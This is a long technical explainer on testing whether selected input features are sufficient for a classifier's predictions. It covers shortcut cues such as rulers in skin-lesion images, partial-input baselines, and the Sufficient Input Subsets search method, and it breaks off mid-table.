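# Verifying that selected input features are sufficient for a classifier's predictions

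## What does it mean for part of an input to be sufficient?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a photograph of a skin lesion to "malignant" or "benign". Its developers usually train it on examples whose correct class, or label, is known, then test how often it is right on examples they held back. An input consists of features, such as the pixels of a picture, the words of a text, or the columns of a table. Roughly speaking, a set of features is sufficient for a prediction if the classifier still makes that prediction when it receives only those features. Researchers look for sufficient sets because a high test score does not show which features the classifier relies on.

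The standard cautionary story is about a skin-cancer classifier that took rulers for a sign of cancer. *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* (Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that was trained on 129,450 images covering 2,032 diseases and performed on par with 21 board-certified dermatologists. The article does not mention rulers, and if anything, its evidence is against the story. It presents saliency maps, which shade each pixel by its influence on the network's output, for nine example images, and concludes that the network focuses on the lesion and ignores background and healthy skin.

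The ruler example comes from what the team reported afterwards. Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist and co-author, told The Daily Beast that dermatologists tend to use a ruler only for lesions that worry them, so a ruler in the team's images was associated with malignancy. The best written source is a short letter, *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* by Narla, Kuprel and colleagues (2018), which Alex (2023) found and quoted in *AI and the ruler*, a post on the blog Weird Universe. The letter says that "the algorithm appeared more likely to interpret images with rulers as malignant". This is a cautious observation, and the surrounding passage gives no counts and describes no test. Retellings make stronger claims. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) say in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* that the classifier based its decisions on rulers. In one version that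 Alex reproduces, saliency methods showed that the ruler was the single most influential thing in the picture.

Better evidence exists for a different, market-approved network. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added six different scale bars to magnified images of 130 lesions (107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas). Without a bar, the network correctly classified 87.9% of the moles as harmless. With four of the six bars, that share fell to between 0% and 43.9%, while the share of melanomas it caught did not change significantly. The lesions were the same throughout, so the bars caused the drop.

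A network can learn to use a weak cue. *Interpretations are useful* (2019) gives a "very rough cursory count" of how many images in ISIC, a public archive of skin lesions, contain some sort of measure: 13% of cancerous images and 5% of benign ones. If the two classes were equally common, calling an image malignant only when it contained a measure would be right just 54% of the time. The networks in that study still learned to exploit the measure. The ISIC 2019 benchmark still contains rulers, band-aids and surgical skin markings, as Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) report in *ICON decomposition*. They also pasted an artificial microscope-lens artifact into a growing share of the melanoma images, from none to 90%, and trained a network on each version. The more often the artifact accompanied melanoma, the more the network relied on it. *CAMEO* (2026) describes a recurring ruler in the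 upper-right corner of images in HAM10000, another widely used collection, and heat maps of the classifier's evidence consistently highlight it.

In data like these, the ruler is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not reliably predict it where the classifier is used. The lesion's appearance is a core feature, one whose connection to the label is what the classifier is meant to learn. Ordinary testing rarely exposes a shortcut because the held-out examples usually come from the same source as the training examples and contain the same rulers. The shortcut can cause errors when there is a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train or test the classifier and the data it is later used on.

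### Two claims under one word

A claim that the ruler is sufficient could mean either that the ruler determines the classifier's output or that it provides all the information anyone could have about the diagnosis.

Take the classifier first. Write f for the classifier, x for one input, S for a set of features and x_S for the values that x has on them. A mask records which features stay visible and which are hidden. Most classifiers cannot accept an input with holes in it, so something has to fill the hidden places, and the values that do so are the completion. The set S is sufficient for the model at x if

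f(x_S, z) = f(x) for every completion z in a stated set Z.

Z may contain a single completion, such as the average value of each feature, or many. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, use a single completion and a threshold. Their f is a score, such as the classifier's probability for a class, and S is sufficient if f(x_S) ≥ τ when average values replace everything outside S. If f is a class probability and τ is above one half, the classifier is guaranteed to predict the same class, but not with the same confidence.

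This definition does not depend on the true labels. For a classifier that always outputs "benign", the empty set is sufficient at every input. Sufficiency is also stricter than the everyday idea of "influencing" a prediction. In the scale-bar experiment, the lesion was not sufficient for the model's prediction, because the output changed from benign to malignant while the lesion stayed the same. But a bar was not sufficient for "malignant" in every picture either. With the worst bar, the network classified all 107 moles as melanomas, but it never detected more than 22 of the 23 melanomas with any bar, so at least one lesion was still classified as benign.

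The other claim is about the world that produced the data. Let X be a random input and Y its true label. The set S is sufficient for the label if

P(Y | X_S) = P(Y | X).

Given the features in S, the others add no information about the label. This time the formula contains a data distribution instead of the classifier, and whether the equation holds depends on that distribution.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference between the two. Malignant and benign lesions are equally likely, and each photograph has two features. The lesion pattern L looks either suspicious or harmless and agrees with the label 80% of the time. The ruler R is either present or absent and agrees with the label 95% of the time, which makes it a far better cue than the ruler in the ISIC count. L and R are independent given the label. A classifier outputs "malignant" when there is a ruler and "benign" when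 there is not, so it is 95% accurate.

For this classifier {R} is sufficient for the model at every input and under every completion, because the output never depends on L. Whether {R} is also sufficient for the label is a matter of arithmetic. Among photographs with a ruler and a suspicious pattern, Bayes' rule gives a chance of malignancy of

(0.95 × 0.80) / (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20) = 0.76 / 0.77 ≈ 0.987.

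With a ruler and a harmless-looking pattern, the chance of malignancy is 0.19 / 0.23 ≈ 0.826. If {R} were sufficient for the label, both numbers would equal 0.95, the chance given the ruler alone.

| Ruler | Lesion pattern | Share of photographs | Chance of malignancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| present | suspicious | 38.5% | 0.987 |
| present | harmless | 11.5% | 0.826 |
| absent | suspicious | 11.5% | 0.174 |
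| absent | harmless | 38.5% | 0.013 |

Accuracy does not reflect this. In every row, the better guess is the one based on the ruler, so even an ideal classifier with access to both features would make the same predictions and score the same 95%. But the ruler-only classifier misses the difference between rows. A patient in the second row has a 17.4% chance of being healthy, compared with 1.3% in the first, which could well matter to a doctor deciding whether to operate.

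So a set can be sufficient for the model but not for the label, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose each photograph has a third feature, the camera clock, which shows morning or afternoon and has nothing to do with the lesion, the ruler or the diagnosis. Then {L, R} is sufficient for the label, since the clock adds no information about it. But suppose a classifier outputs "malignant" for every morning photograph and "benign" for every afternoon one. Changing the clock while keeping L and R fixed flips its output, so {L, R} is not sufficient for that classifier at any input.

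### Necessary, minimal, smallest

A set of features is necessary for a prediction if replacing it, while keeping everything else, changes the prediction. For a given way of replacing features, a set S is necessary exactly when the features outside S are not sufficient. Some explanation methods look for small necessary sets. In *What made you do this?*, Carter and colleagues prefer to look for sufficient sets. They object that searching for necessary sets can turn up adversarial artifacts, small changes that alter the prediction but are hard to interpret, and that the resulting explanation still depends on the rest of the input.

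The whole input is always sufficient for the model, so the informative sets are the minimal ones, from which no feature can be dropped without losing sufficiency. In the ruler example, {L, R} is sufficient for the model but not minimal, because L can be dropped. The same set is minimal for the label, because dropping either feature changes the probabilities in the table.

One prediction can have several minimal sufficient sets. Imagine a classifier that outputs "malignant" if it finds a ruler or an ink mark, and a photograph that contains both. Either is sufficient by itself, so neither is necessary. If the classifier instead requires both, the only minimal set contains the ruler and the ink mark, and each is necessary. Carter and colleagues show that, in general versions of these two cases, their search procedure returns one set for each alternative in an "or" and a single combined set for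 an "and". They also found the "or" pattern in a beer review that praises the smell in several places. The procedure returned three separate groups of words, each enough for the network to predict a high aroma rating.

So finding one sufficient set without a ruler in it does not show that a classifier doesn't rely on rulers, because the ruler alone may be a second sufficient set. This procedure returns a list of non-overlapping sets, which can miss some sufficient sets. For example, if a classifier goes by majority vote among three features and all three point to "malignant", any two of them form a minimal sufficient set. Every two of those sets share a feature, so the list can include only one of them. One reason for requiring non-overlapping sets is to keep the list short enough to read.

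A minimal sufficient set may not be the smallest one. A classifier might output "malignant" if it detects a ruler, or if the lesion is both dark and irregular. In a photograph with all three features, {ruler} and {dark, irregular} are both minimal, but a search for the smallest set would report only {ruler}.

### Core features and shortcuts, formally

The definition of a core feature given above appeals to what the task intends, which no formula can read off the data. A recent proposal replaces the intention with a comparison of two distributions. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, split the input z into two parts, z_core and z_spurious, and require that

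- during training, z_spurious and the target y are dependent given z_core;
- during deployment, z_spurious and y are independent given z_core.

The second condition is the same as sufficiency for the label. The core features are sufficient in deployment but not in training, where the spurious part adds information about the label. In this account, a model has learned a shortcut if it relies on z_spurious. The ruler in the example easily meets the first condition, because the chance of malignancy among suspicious-looking lesions is 0.987 with a ruler and 0.174 without one. Whether it meets the second depends on how people use rulers where the classifier is deployed, which cannot be determined from the training data.

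We can tell what is irrelevant when a model predicts which of two optimization algorithms will do better on a given mathematical function. Both algorithms use only the order of the function's values, so stretching the values without reordering them doesn't change the correct answer. In experiments, however, it changed the models' predictions, and the share of variance that one model explained (R²) fell from 0.85 to 0.23. Nobody has such a guarantee of what is irrelevant for skin lesions. The second condition for calling a feature spurious is also demanding. A ruler that stayed slightly informative at a new clinic would not count as spurious, even if a classifier that relied on it lost nearly all its advantage over guessing.

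Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) note in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* that the field has no unified definition of a shortcut. Some researchers call a feature a shortcut if it fails under distribution shift, others if its link to the label is not causal, and others if tiny adversarial changes to the input can disrupt it. Li, Gai and Zhang define a core feature as one whose value two inputs share if and only if they share a label. The lesion pattern L is right only 80% of the time, so it is not a core feature under this definition, and the example has none.

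The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses "spurious correlation" for a pattern in the data and "shortcut" for a model's use of that pattern. In the survey, whether a feature is relevant depends on the task. Water in the background is spurious if the task is to recognize waterbirds by their bodies, but relevant if the task is to sort birds by habitat. The survey also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds appearing on water, from those introduced by data collection, such as a photographer's signature on the pictures of one class. Rulers in lesion images seem closer to the signature, since they do not occur naturally with lesions.

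### What a certificate has to state

A sufficiency certificate is a checkable statement that a set of features is sufficient, together with the conditions under which this holds. It has to name the set, the input or inputs it covers, and the model, because a set that is sufficient for one network may not be sufficient for another. In *Overinterpretation*, Carter and colleagues used one network to choose 5% of the pixels in each picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and removed the rest. That network still classified 94.8% of the pictures correctly. A second network, with the same design and training data but a different random start, classified 25.8% of the same reduced pictures correctly.

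Naming the model includes saying what counts as the same output. Suppose a better classifier reports the probabilities in the table instead of yes or no. For a photograph with a ruler, {R} is then sufficient for "at least 0.8 malignant", whatever L is, but not for "at least 0.9".

The certificate should also state which completions, or ways of filling in the rest of the input, were permitted. A mole may well look sufficient for "benign" when the area around it is always filled with plain skin, but the same mole fails the test once the permitted completions include a scale bar.

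Finally, a claim about the label is meaningful only for a given data distribution, while a claim about the model needs a distribution only if it is about averages. An example of such an average is that the prediction stays the same for 99% of completions drawn at random from the data. The ruler-only classifier's certificate for {R} holds for both values of L, so it needs no distribution and would remain true at a clinic that photographs every mole beside a ruler.

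## What do tests on hand-chosen parts of the input reveal?

The simplest test for a shortcut is to give a classifier only a part of the input that should not be enough for the task and measure how often it gets the label right. For skin lesions, that part could be the photograph with the lesion cut out. A person, rather than a search algorithm, chooses the part from knowledge of the task and uses the same part for every input.

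Researchers test a hand-chosen part of the input in two ways. The first is to train a new classifier, called a partial-input baseline, on that part alone. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, list the steps: choose the part, cut every training and test example down to it, train a new model from scratch, and test it on the reduced test examples. The baseline's accuracy measures a property of the dataset. If it is better than guessing, the part carries information about the label. The second way is to give the part to a classifier trained on full inputs, with a completion such as black pixels in place of the rest, and the result applies only to that classifier.

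Beating chance in either test is much weaker than sufficiency for the label, since the rest of the input may still add information.

### Inference without the premise

In natural-language inference, a classifier takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The hypothesis alone should not be enough to determine the label. For SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 such pairs, crowd workers read a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label.

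Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right on 67.0% of SNLI's test examples, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset made in a similar way, it scored 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35%. The classifier's cues came from the habits of the workers who wrote the hypotheses. An easy way to contradict a caption is to write that nobody is there, or that everyone is sleeping. Neutral hypotheses tend to be longer because workers added a purpose or a cause. Entailed ones tend to use general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", which may have been encouraged by an example in the workers' instructions that turned two dogs running through a field into "There are animals outdoors".

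Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, repeated the test on ten datasets and beat always guessing the most common label on six. The largest relative gains came where people had written the hypotheses (69.0% against 34.3% on SNLI). On three of the five datasets where people had only judged ready-made pairs, the hypothesis-only model did no better than that guess. But it scored 86.6% on a dataset that researchers had converted automatically from linguistic annotations, above the best published result for models that read both sentences (80.6%), so strong cues can arise without crowd writers. Having language models write the hypotheses doesn't remove the cues either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on such data. The classifiers transferred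 better between datasets written by different language models than to SNLI, so the language models may write in similar ways.

These results concern the datasets, but Gururangan and colleagues also concluded that models that read both sentences rely heavily on the cues. They split the SNLI test set into examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got right and examples it got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The gap suggests that the model relied on the cues, but a model that only copied the hypothesis-only classifier would have scored zero on the second group, so this model must also have used something else.

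Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested more directly whether models rely on the hypothesis alone. They took examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple bag-of-words model had classified correctly, kept the hypothesis, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. She is in a lush green field in the original premise and in the Sahara in the edited one, which changes the label from contradiction to entailment. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer both times.

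A full-input RoBERTa, a language model trained on the unedited SNLI data, gave the new correct answer for 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples. On 300 edited examples from a related task, accuracy was about 75%. So the model did use the premise, even though its training data was full of cues. But accuracy was only 42% when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment, which doesn't fit the paper's summary that the model was consistently above 70%. The paper's title is also a little too strong. Its conclusion is more careful, describing a good partial-input baseline as a warning that full-input models might be ignoring the rest of the input.

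### Pictures without the object

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) ran both versions of the test on image backgrounds, so backgrounds are a good case for comparing the two. They sorted pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle, and removed the objects. Models they trained on the backgrounds alone were right 40–50% of the time, against 11% for random guessing, so the backgrounds carry a lot of information about the class.

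How accurately a full-image model classifies the same backgrounds depends on its training. In one test set, a patchwork of the surrounding background covered the object. Models trained on full images with the nine classes scored 41–46% on it, while models trained on ImageNet's original, much finer classes scored 12–21%, in some cases barely better than guessing. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference, but it shows that the accuracy of a background-only baseline can't be used to estimate how well a given full-image model can classify from the background.

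They also kept the object and changed the background. With a background from another picture of the same class, accuracy was 6–14 percentage points higher than with a random background for the models with the finer training, and 13–22 points higher for the others. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made a model predict the background's class. In those cases, the object was visible but not sufficient for the model's prediction. In 2020 the more accurate models tended to depend less on backgrounds, but better pretraining does not guarantee this. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) finds a larger accuracy gap between matching and random backgrounds for DINOv2, a newer pretrained vision model, than for standard networks trained only on ImageNet.

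In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) test networks that cut a picture into patches, 196 in their case, and can run with some of them missing, so the gaps don't have to be filled. They remove one patch at a time and record how far the confidence in the correct class falls. They then divide the average fall for patches outside a hand-drawn box around the object by the average fall for patches inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the surroundings matter more than the object. The ratio differed substantially between models with the same design but different training. The test can miss a cue that covers two patches if either patch alone is enough for the prediction.

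In medicine, the hidden part is usually the organ with the disease. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) studied five conditions using 93,203 chest X-rays from the public PadChest collection. They trained the same network on five versions of the images: complete, without the lungs, without a rectangle around the lungs, with only the lungs, and with only that rectangle. They measured AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random image with the condition than to a random image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

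Even with the whole rectangle hidden, the AUC was at least 0.74 for every condition and at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs). Signs of age or sex could explain some of this performance, but a simple model given the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached only 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia. For all five conditions, models trained on complete images also did better on images without lungs than on images with only lungs.

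These results are evidence of shortcuts, but that interpretation assumes the hidden part contains all the core features, and an outline of the lungs does not. It leaves the heart visible, and an enlarged heart is one of the five conditions. Fluid can also collect outside the outline. The team therefore showed masked images to a radiology resident, who found only 2 of the 35 cases of disease in images without lungs, one of them an enlarged heart. The resident also had difficulty with complete images, so the masking may not account for all the missed cases.

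What the networks used instead is mostly unknown. When the networks looked for enlarged hearts, the team's heat maps highlighted pacemakers, but they also highlighted the edges of images for no apparent reason. Chest drains are a better-understood cue. Doctors use these tubes to treat a collapsed lung, and *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a network detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 in images with drains and 0.770 in images without.

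A drop in a model's score on images from another collection does not show that the model had learned a shortcut. Models trained without the lungs fell to between 0.51 and 0.63 on complete images from another collection, as would be expected if their cues were specific to PadChest. But models trained on only the lungs also fell, to between 0.53 and 0.60.

### Image questions without the image

Developers often test multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, with questions about pictures. The question alone should not be enough to answer correctly. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six benchmarks without the images. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images, and they often described the missing image in detail.

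Asadi and colleagues also built a partial-input baseline by training a small text-only model on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with all images removed. On held-out questions, it outscored every multimodal model they compared it with, and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Many of the answers can therefore be predicted from the wording of the questions and answer options alone.

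The figure of 70–80% exaggerates the problem, however, because it gives credit for lucky guesses. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this with

ρ = (a_blind − c) / (a_image − c),

where a_blind and a_image are the accuracies without and with the image, and c is the accuracy of random guessing. On two benchmarks, the uncorrected ratios for one model were almost the same, 0.83 and 0.85. After correction they were 0.27 and 0.66. The correction matters for the *Mirage* results too. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark with four answer options per question, GPT-5.1 got 47.9% right without images and 76.0% with them. The plain ratio is 0.63 and the corrected one is 0.45. That is still a lot for a benchmark whose makers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve.

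How the image is removed also affects the result. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy was lower than when they just left the image out, so benchmark makers who use the "please guess" version may miss some cues. A model can also decline to answer, as GPT-5.5 did in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), where it returned nothing for 79% of the questions without an image. This is arguably the right behavior, but it reveals little about whether the questions contain cues. At least one of the five models in that study answered 2,190 of the 4,751 questions correctly without the image.

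Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning a benchmark by deleting every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed 74–77% of the questions from three benchmarks. Many of those questions may have been fine, because a model can guess the right answer by chance. With five answer options, at least one of three models guessing independently would be right on 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of the questions. The deletion rule also partly causes the fall in accuracy on the remaining questions (from 61.5% to 15.4% for GPT-5.1 on one benchmark), since it keeps only questions that the model answered incorrectly without the image.

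Some newer benchmarks are much harder to solve without the visual input. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% on 522 visual tasks and 6.6% with the images and videos removed. Without them, the model solved only four tasks on all three attempts, and most of its other successes look like lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers. By contrast, models in *HumanVQA* (2026) still scored 49–60% without the image, compared with 57–94% with it.

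A model with a high blind score can answer without the image, but it may still use the image when there is one, and Asadi and colleagues do not claim otherwise. The question may therefore be sufficient when the completion is "no image", even if a different image would change the answer.

### Changing the cue and keeping the rest

To find out whether a model uses a cue, one can leave the input whole and change only the cue. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate this for text classifiers:

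1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface cues. It writes each cue as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation".
2. A statistical test keeps the cues that are associated with a label, and a second portion of the data has to confirm the association.
3. The procedure then looks at examples that have the cue but a different label. A cue stays on the list if the classifier wrongly predicts the associated label more often on these than on examples without the cue.
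4. A language model rewrites examples so that the cue disappears but the correct label stays the same. The code checks that the cue is gone, and another language model checks the label.
5. The procedure compares the classifier's probability for the associated label before and after the edit. If it falls significantly, and by more than a small threshold, the classifier counts as using the cue.

On MultiNLI, ten cues passed the statistical tests. The edits confirmed that BERT, an older language model, uses nine of them and that RoBERTa uses six. One cue, an "always" or "every" in the premise together with a "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, multiplied the odds of its associated label by about ten, yet neither model met the criterion for using it. A model therefore may not use a cue that is strong in the data, and two models trained on the same data can use different cues.

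In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label and 6 did not. An edit can also change more than the cue, and the procedure removes co-occurring cues together, so the measured effect is an upper bound on each cue's effect. The list of cues omits those that nobody can write as a line of code, such as a topic or a style.

A failure to confirm a cue also needs careful interpretation. For movie reviews, *UNMASK* confirmed none of the 13 word cues it could test. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a success, because the task is about words like these. But an edit that removes one negative word and keeps the review negative has to leave or add other negative wording. The classifier may therefore use words of this kind and still make the same prediction, because the remaining words are also sufficient.

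Sounds are harder to rewrite, so *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) compares separate recordings. The researchers chose five target sounds and, for each, a second sound that often accompanies it, such as applause with laughter. For every pair, they built a clean dataset without the second sound and a contaminated dataset with the second sound in every clip of the target sound. They trained a classifier on each dataset and tested both classifiers on clean and contaminated clips. The score is the average of the share of target clips and the share of other clips that the classifier gets right, so a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 0.5.

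| Target (second sound) | Clean training, clean test | Clean training, contaminated test | Contaminated training, contaminated test | Contaminated training, clean test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause (laughter) | 0.899 | 0.801 | 0.943 | 0.868 |
| Dog (clock) | 0.856 | 0.821 | 0.791 | 0.797 |
| Bird (wind) | 0.762 | 0.845 | 0.889 | 0.713 |
| Car (male speech) | 0.807 | 0.813 | 0.897 | 0.767 |
| Liquid (female speech) | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.847 | 0.579 |

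Bolaños and colleagues count a shortcut as learned if the classifier trained on contaminated clips does significantly worse on clean ones. It did for every pair except dog and clock, and that exception shows that a classifier doesn't always come to depend on a cue present in every training clip of a class. The evidence is clearest for liquid, where the classifier trained on clean clips did equally well on both test sets, so the other classifier's drop from 0.847 to 0.579 must come from its training. The evidence is weaker for birds, because even the classifier trained without wind did better on clips with wind (0.845 against 0.762). This difference could account for nearly half of the other classifier's drop.

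### Cues that no single part contains

A partial-input baseline that does no better than chance rules out shortcuts only in the part of the input it was given, taken alone. In the following constructed example, that part carries no information about the label, but the data still contain a perfect shortcut.

Two clinics each supply half of the photographs, and half of each clinic's lesions are malignant. Clinic A puts an ink dot on every lesion before photographing it, and clinic B never does. Clinic A adds a ruler when a lesion is malignant, while clinic B adds one when a lesion is benign, to track its growth.

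| Ink dot on the lesion | Ruler beside it | Share of photographs | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 25% | malignant |
| yes | no | 25% | benign |
| no | yes | 25% | benign |
| no | no | 25% | malignant |

If the investigator hides the lesion and trains a classifier on the background, it gets 50% accuracy, because half of the photographs with a ruler are malignant and so are half of those without. A classifier trained on only the lesion gets 80% if, as in the earlier example, the lesion's pattern agrees with the label 80% of the time at both clinics. The ink dot doesn't help it. Both results look reassuring, but a classifier trained on the full picture can reach 100% by checking whether the dot and ruler are both present or both absent, without using the lesion's pattern at all. At a third clinic that uses ink dots but no rulers, it would classify every lesion as benign.

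Feng and colleagues built the same kind of trap into SNLI, with one code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis that reveal the label only in combination. They also looked for natural cases by adding just the last noun of the premise to the input of a classifier that saw only the hypothesis, which raised its accuracy on SNLI from 70.1% to 74.6%. With "camera" as the extra word, for example, it correctly labeled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, probably because people near cameras in the training captions tend to smile. Some of these nouns are relevant evidence, though, since a premise that ends in "train" does make it more likely that a boy is playing with toys. A clearer natural case is word overlap between premise and hypothesis, which *UNMASK* found to be associated with entailment and which can't be detected from either sentence alone.

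Screening features one at a time has the same gap. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, search datasets of encrypted network traffic for shortcuts by ranking each data field by its statistical association with the label, without training any classifier. They argue that any field a model exploits as a shortcut must have some association with the label. The ruler and the ink dot are a counterexample, because neither is associated with the label on its own.

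The same caution applies when dataset makers use the test as a quality check. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces an image collection, removed the objects from one set of pictures, found accuracy of only about 14%, and concluded that the background offers no useful guidance. This is good evidence about the background alone. The paper also found that a model trained on complete pictures did about as well after a uniform color replaced the background. Only this second check could expose useful information in the combination of background and object.

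A shortcut can also lie entirely within the part of the input that people consider legitimate. Sourget and colleagues also ran their masking test on eye photographs, in which doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc. The AUC was at most 0.58 with the disc hidden and 0.78 with only the disc visible, as one would hope. When they slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc in photographs of only one class, the disc-only model's AUC rose to 1.0. The model was apparently using the size of the disc, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma.

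## How is a small sufficient set found for one prediction?

A search algorithm can look for a sufficient set in each input separately, so it can find cues that nobody thought to test by hand. It can't try every set, because an input with p features has 2^p subsets, which is more than 10^300 for an image of only 1,024 pixels. Practical methods take shortcuts, so the set they return depends on the search as well as on the classifier.

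### Hiding one feature at a time

The procedure that Carter and colleagues introduced in *What made you do this?* is called Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS). It needs only a completion, a threshold τ, and the classifier's confidence in the class it predicted:

1. Start with the whole input visible. Try hiding each feature in turn, then hide the one whose loss leaves the highest confidence.
2. Repeat with the remaining features until none are visible, and record the order.
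3. Restore the features in reverse order, starting with the last one hidden, until the confidence reaches τ. The visible features are the sufficient set.
4. Hide that set permanently and search the other features for another one. Stop when they no longer reach τ together.

Suppose a classifier's confidence in "malignant" is 0.05 with nothing visible. A ruler adds 0.45, a dark lesion 0.30 and an ink mark 0.15, while hair across the lesion subtracts 0.05. The threshold is 0.75.

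| Feature hidden | Still visible | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| none | ruler, dark lesion, ink mark, hair | 0.90 |
| hair | ruler, dark lesion, ink mark | 0.95 |
| ink mark | ruler, dark lesion | 0.80 |
| dark lesion | ruler | 0.50 |
| ruler | nothing | 0.05 |

Restoring the ruler gives a confidence of 0.50, and then restoring the dark lesion gives 0.80, so these two form the sufficient set. The ink mark and the hair together reach only 0.15, so there is no second set. Hiding the hair raised the confidence, which shows that a classifier can be more confident about part of a picture than about all of it. Step 2 continues after the confidence first drops below τ because it may rise again.

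Starting from the full input helps with features that matter only in combination. If a classifier requires both a ruler and an ink mark, adding just one of them to an empty picture doesn't change the prediction, so a search that starts from an empty picture and adds features one at a time finds no evidence that either matters.

Dropping any single feature from the returned set takes the confidence below τ. When exactly that set was visible, the search tried hiding each of its features and chose the one whose removal left the highest confidence. That confidence was below τ, because otherwise step 3 would have stopped one feature earlier. Hiding any other feature left the confidence no higher, so it was also below τ.

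The set can still contain a much smaller sufficient one. Suppose a photograph shows a ruler, an ink mark and hair, and the confidence is 0.90 with all three. It falls to 0.70 without the ruler, and to 0.60 without the ink mark or without the hair. The ruler alone gives 0.80, while either of the others alone gives 0.10. The search hides the ruler first and never tests it by itself, so it returns all three features even though the ruler would have been enough. This can't happen with a linear classifier, because the search picks the features with the largest contributions, and no other set of the same size gives a higher confidence.

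SIS also doesn't explain default decisions. If a classifier outputs "benign" unless it finds something suspicious, the completion alone may already reach τ, in which case the procedure returns no set.

Early results suggested the sets could be meaningful. Carter and colleagues applied SIS to 422 networks that predict whether a given protein binds to a stretch of DNA. The sets matched the known binding patterns more closely than the parts other explanation methods selected. Grouping similar sets from many inputs also showed differences between classifiers. For handwritten 4s, one network's sets were mostly short connected strokes, while another's were pixels from all over the digit.

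### Hiding pixels in batches

Hiding the first feature takes p evaluations of the classifier, the second takes p − 1, and so on, so finding one set takes p(p + 1)/2 evaluations, which is of order p². For the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, this is 524,800 evaluations, which took 30 to 60 seconds on one graphics processor. The ImageNet images that Carter and colleagues used in *Overinterpretation* have 89,401 pixels, so one set would take about 4 billion evaluations.

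They therefore developed a faster version, Batched Gradient SIS. It computes the gradient of the confidence with respect to the mask, which estimates for every pixel at once how the confidence would change if that pixel faded slightly toward its replacement. The algorithm hides the k pixels whose removal should lower the confidence least, computes a new gradient, and repeats until no pixels are visible. Then it restores the pixels one batch at a time. This reduces the work from order p² evaluations to order p/k gradient evaluations. With k = 100, each picture takes 895 gradients, and the team could process 32 pictures in one to two minutes.

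The resulting set is still guaranteed to be sufficient, because the algorithm checks the confidence after restoring each batch. But it may be larger than necessary, because a gradient describes the effect of a small change, not of hiding a pixel completely, and the algorithm restores all 100 pixels of a batch even if one would be enough.

### Confident predictions from 5% of the pixels

*Overinterpretation* (2020) is the best-known application of SIS, and most of the networks it studies are convolutional designs from the mid-2010s. Carter and colleagues say that a classifier overinterprets a picture when it finds strong evidence for a class in regions that contain nothing meaningful to a person. On CIFAR-10, the sets that gave 99% confidence covered an average of only 2.2–2.5% of the picture, or about 25 pixels.

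In the main experiment, they ranked each picture's pixels by the order in which SIS hid them, kept the last 5% and set the rest to zero. For comparison, they did the same with a random 5% of pixels. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, with accuracy on CIFAR-10-C in brackets. CIFAR-10-C is a version of the test pictures with added noise, blur and other corruptions.

| Training pictures | Test pictures | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
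|---|---|---|---|---|
| full | full | 92.5 (69.4) | 95.2 (75.1) | 93.7 (74.1) |
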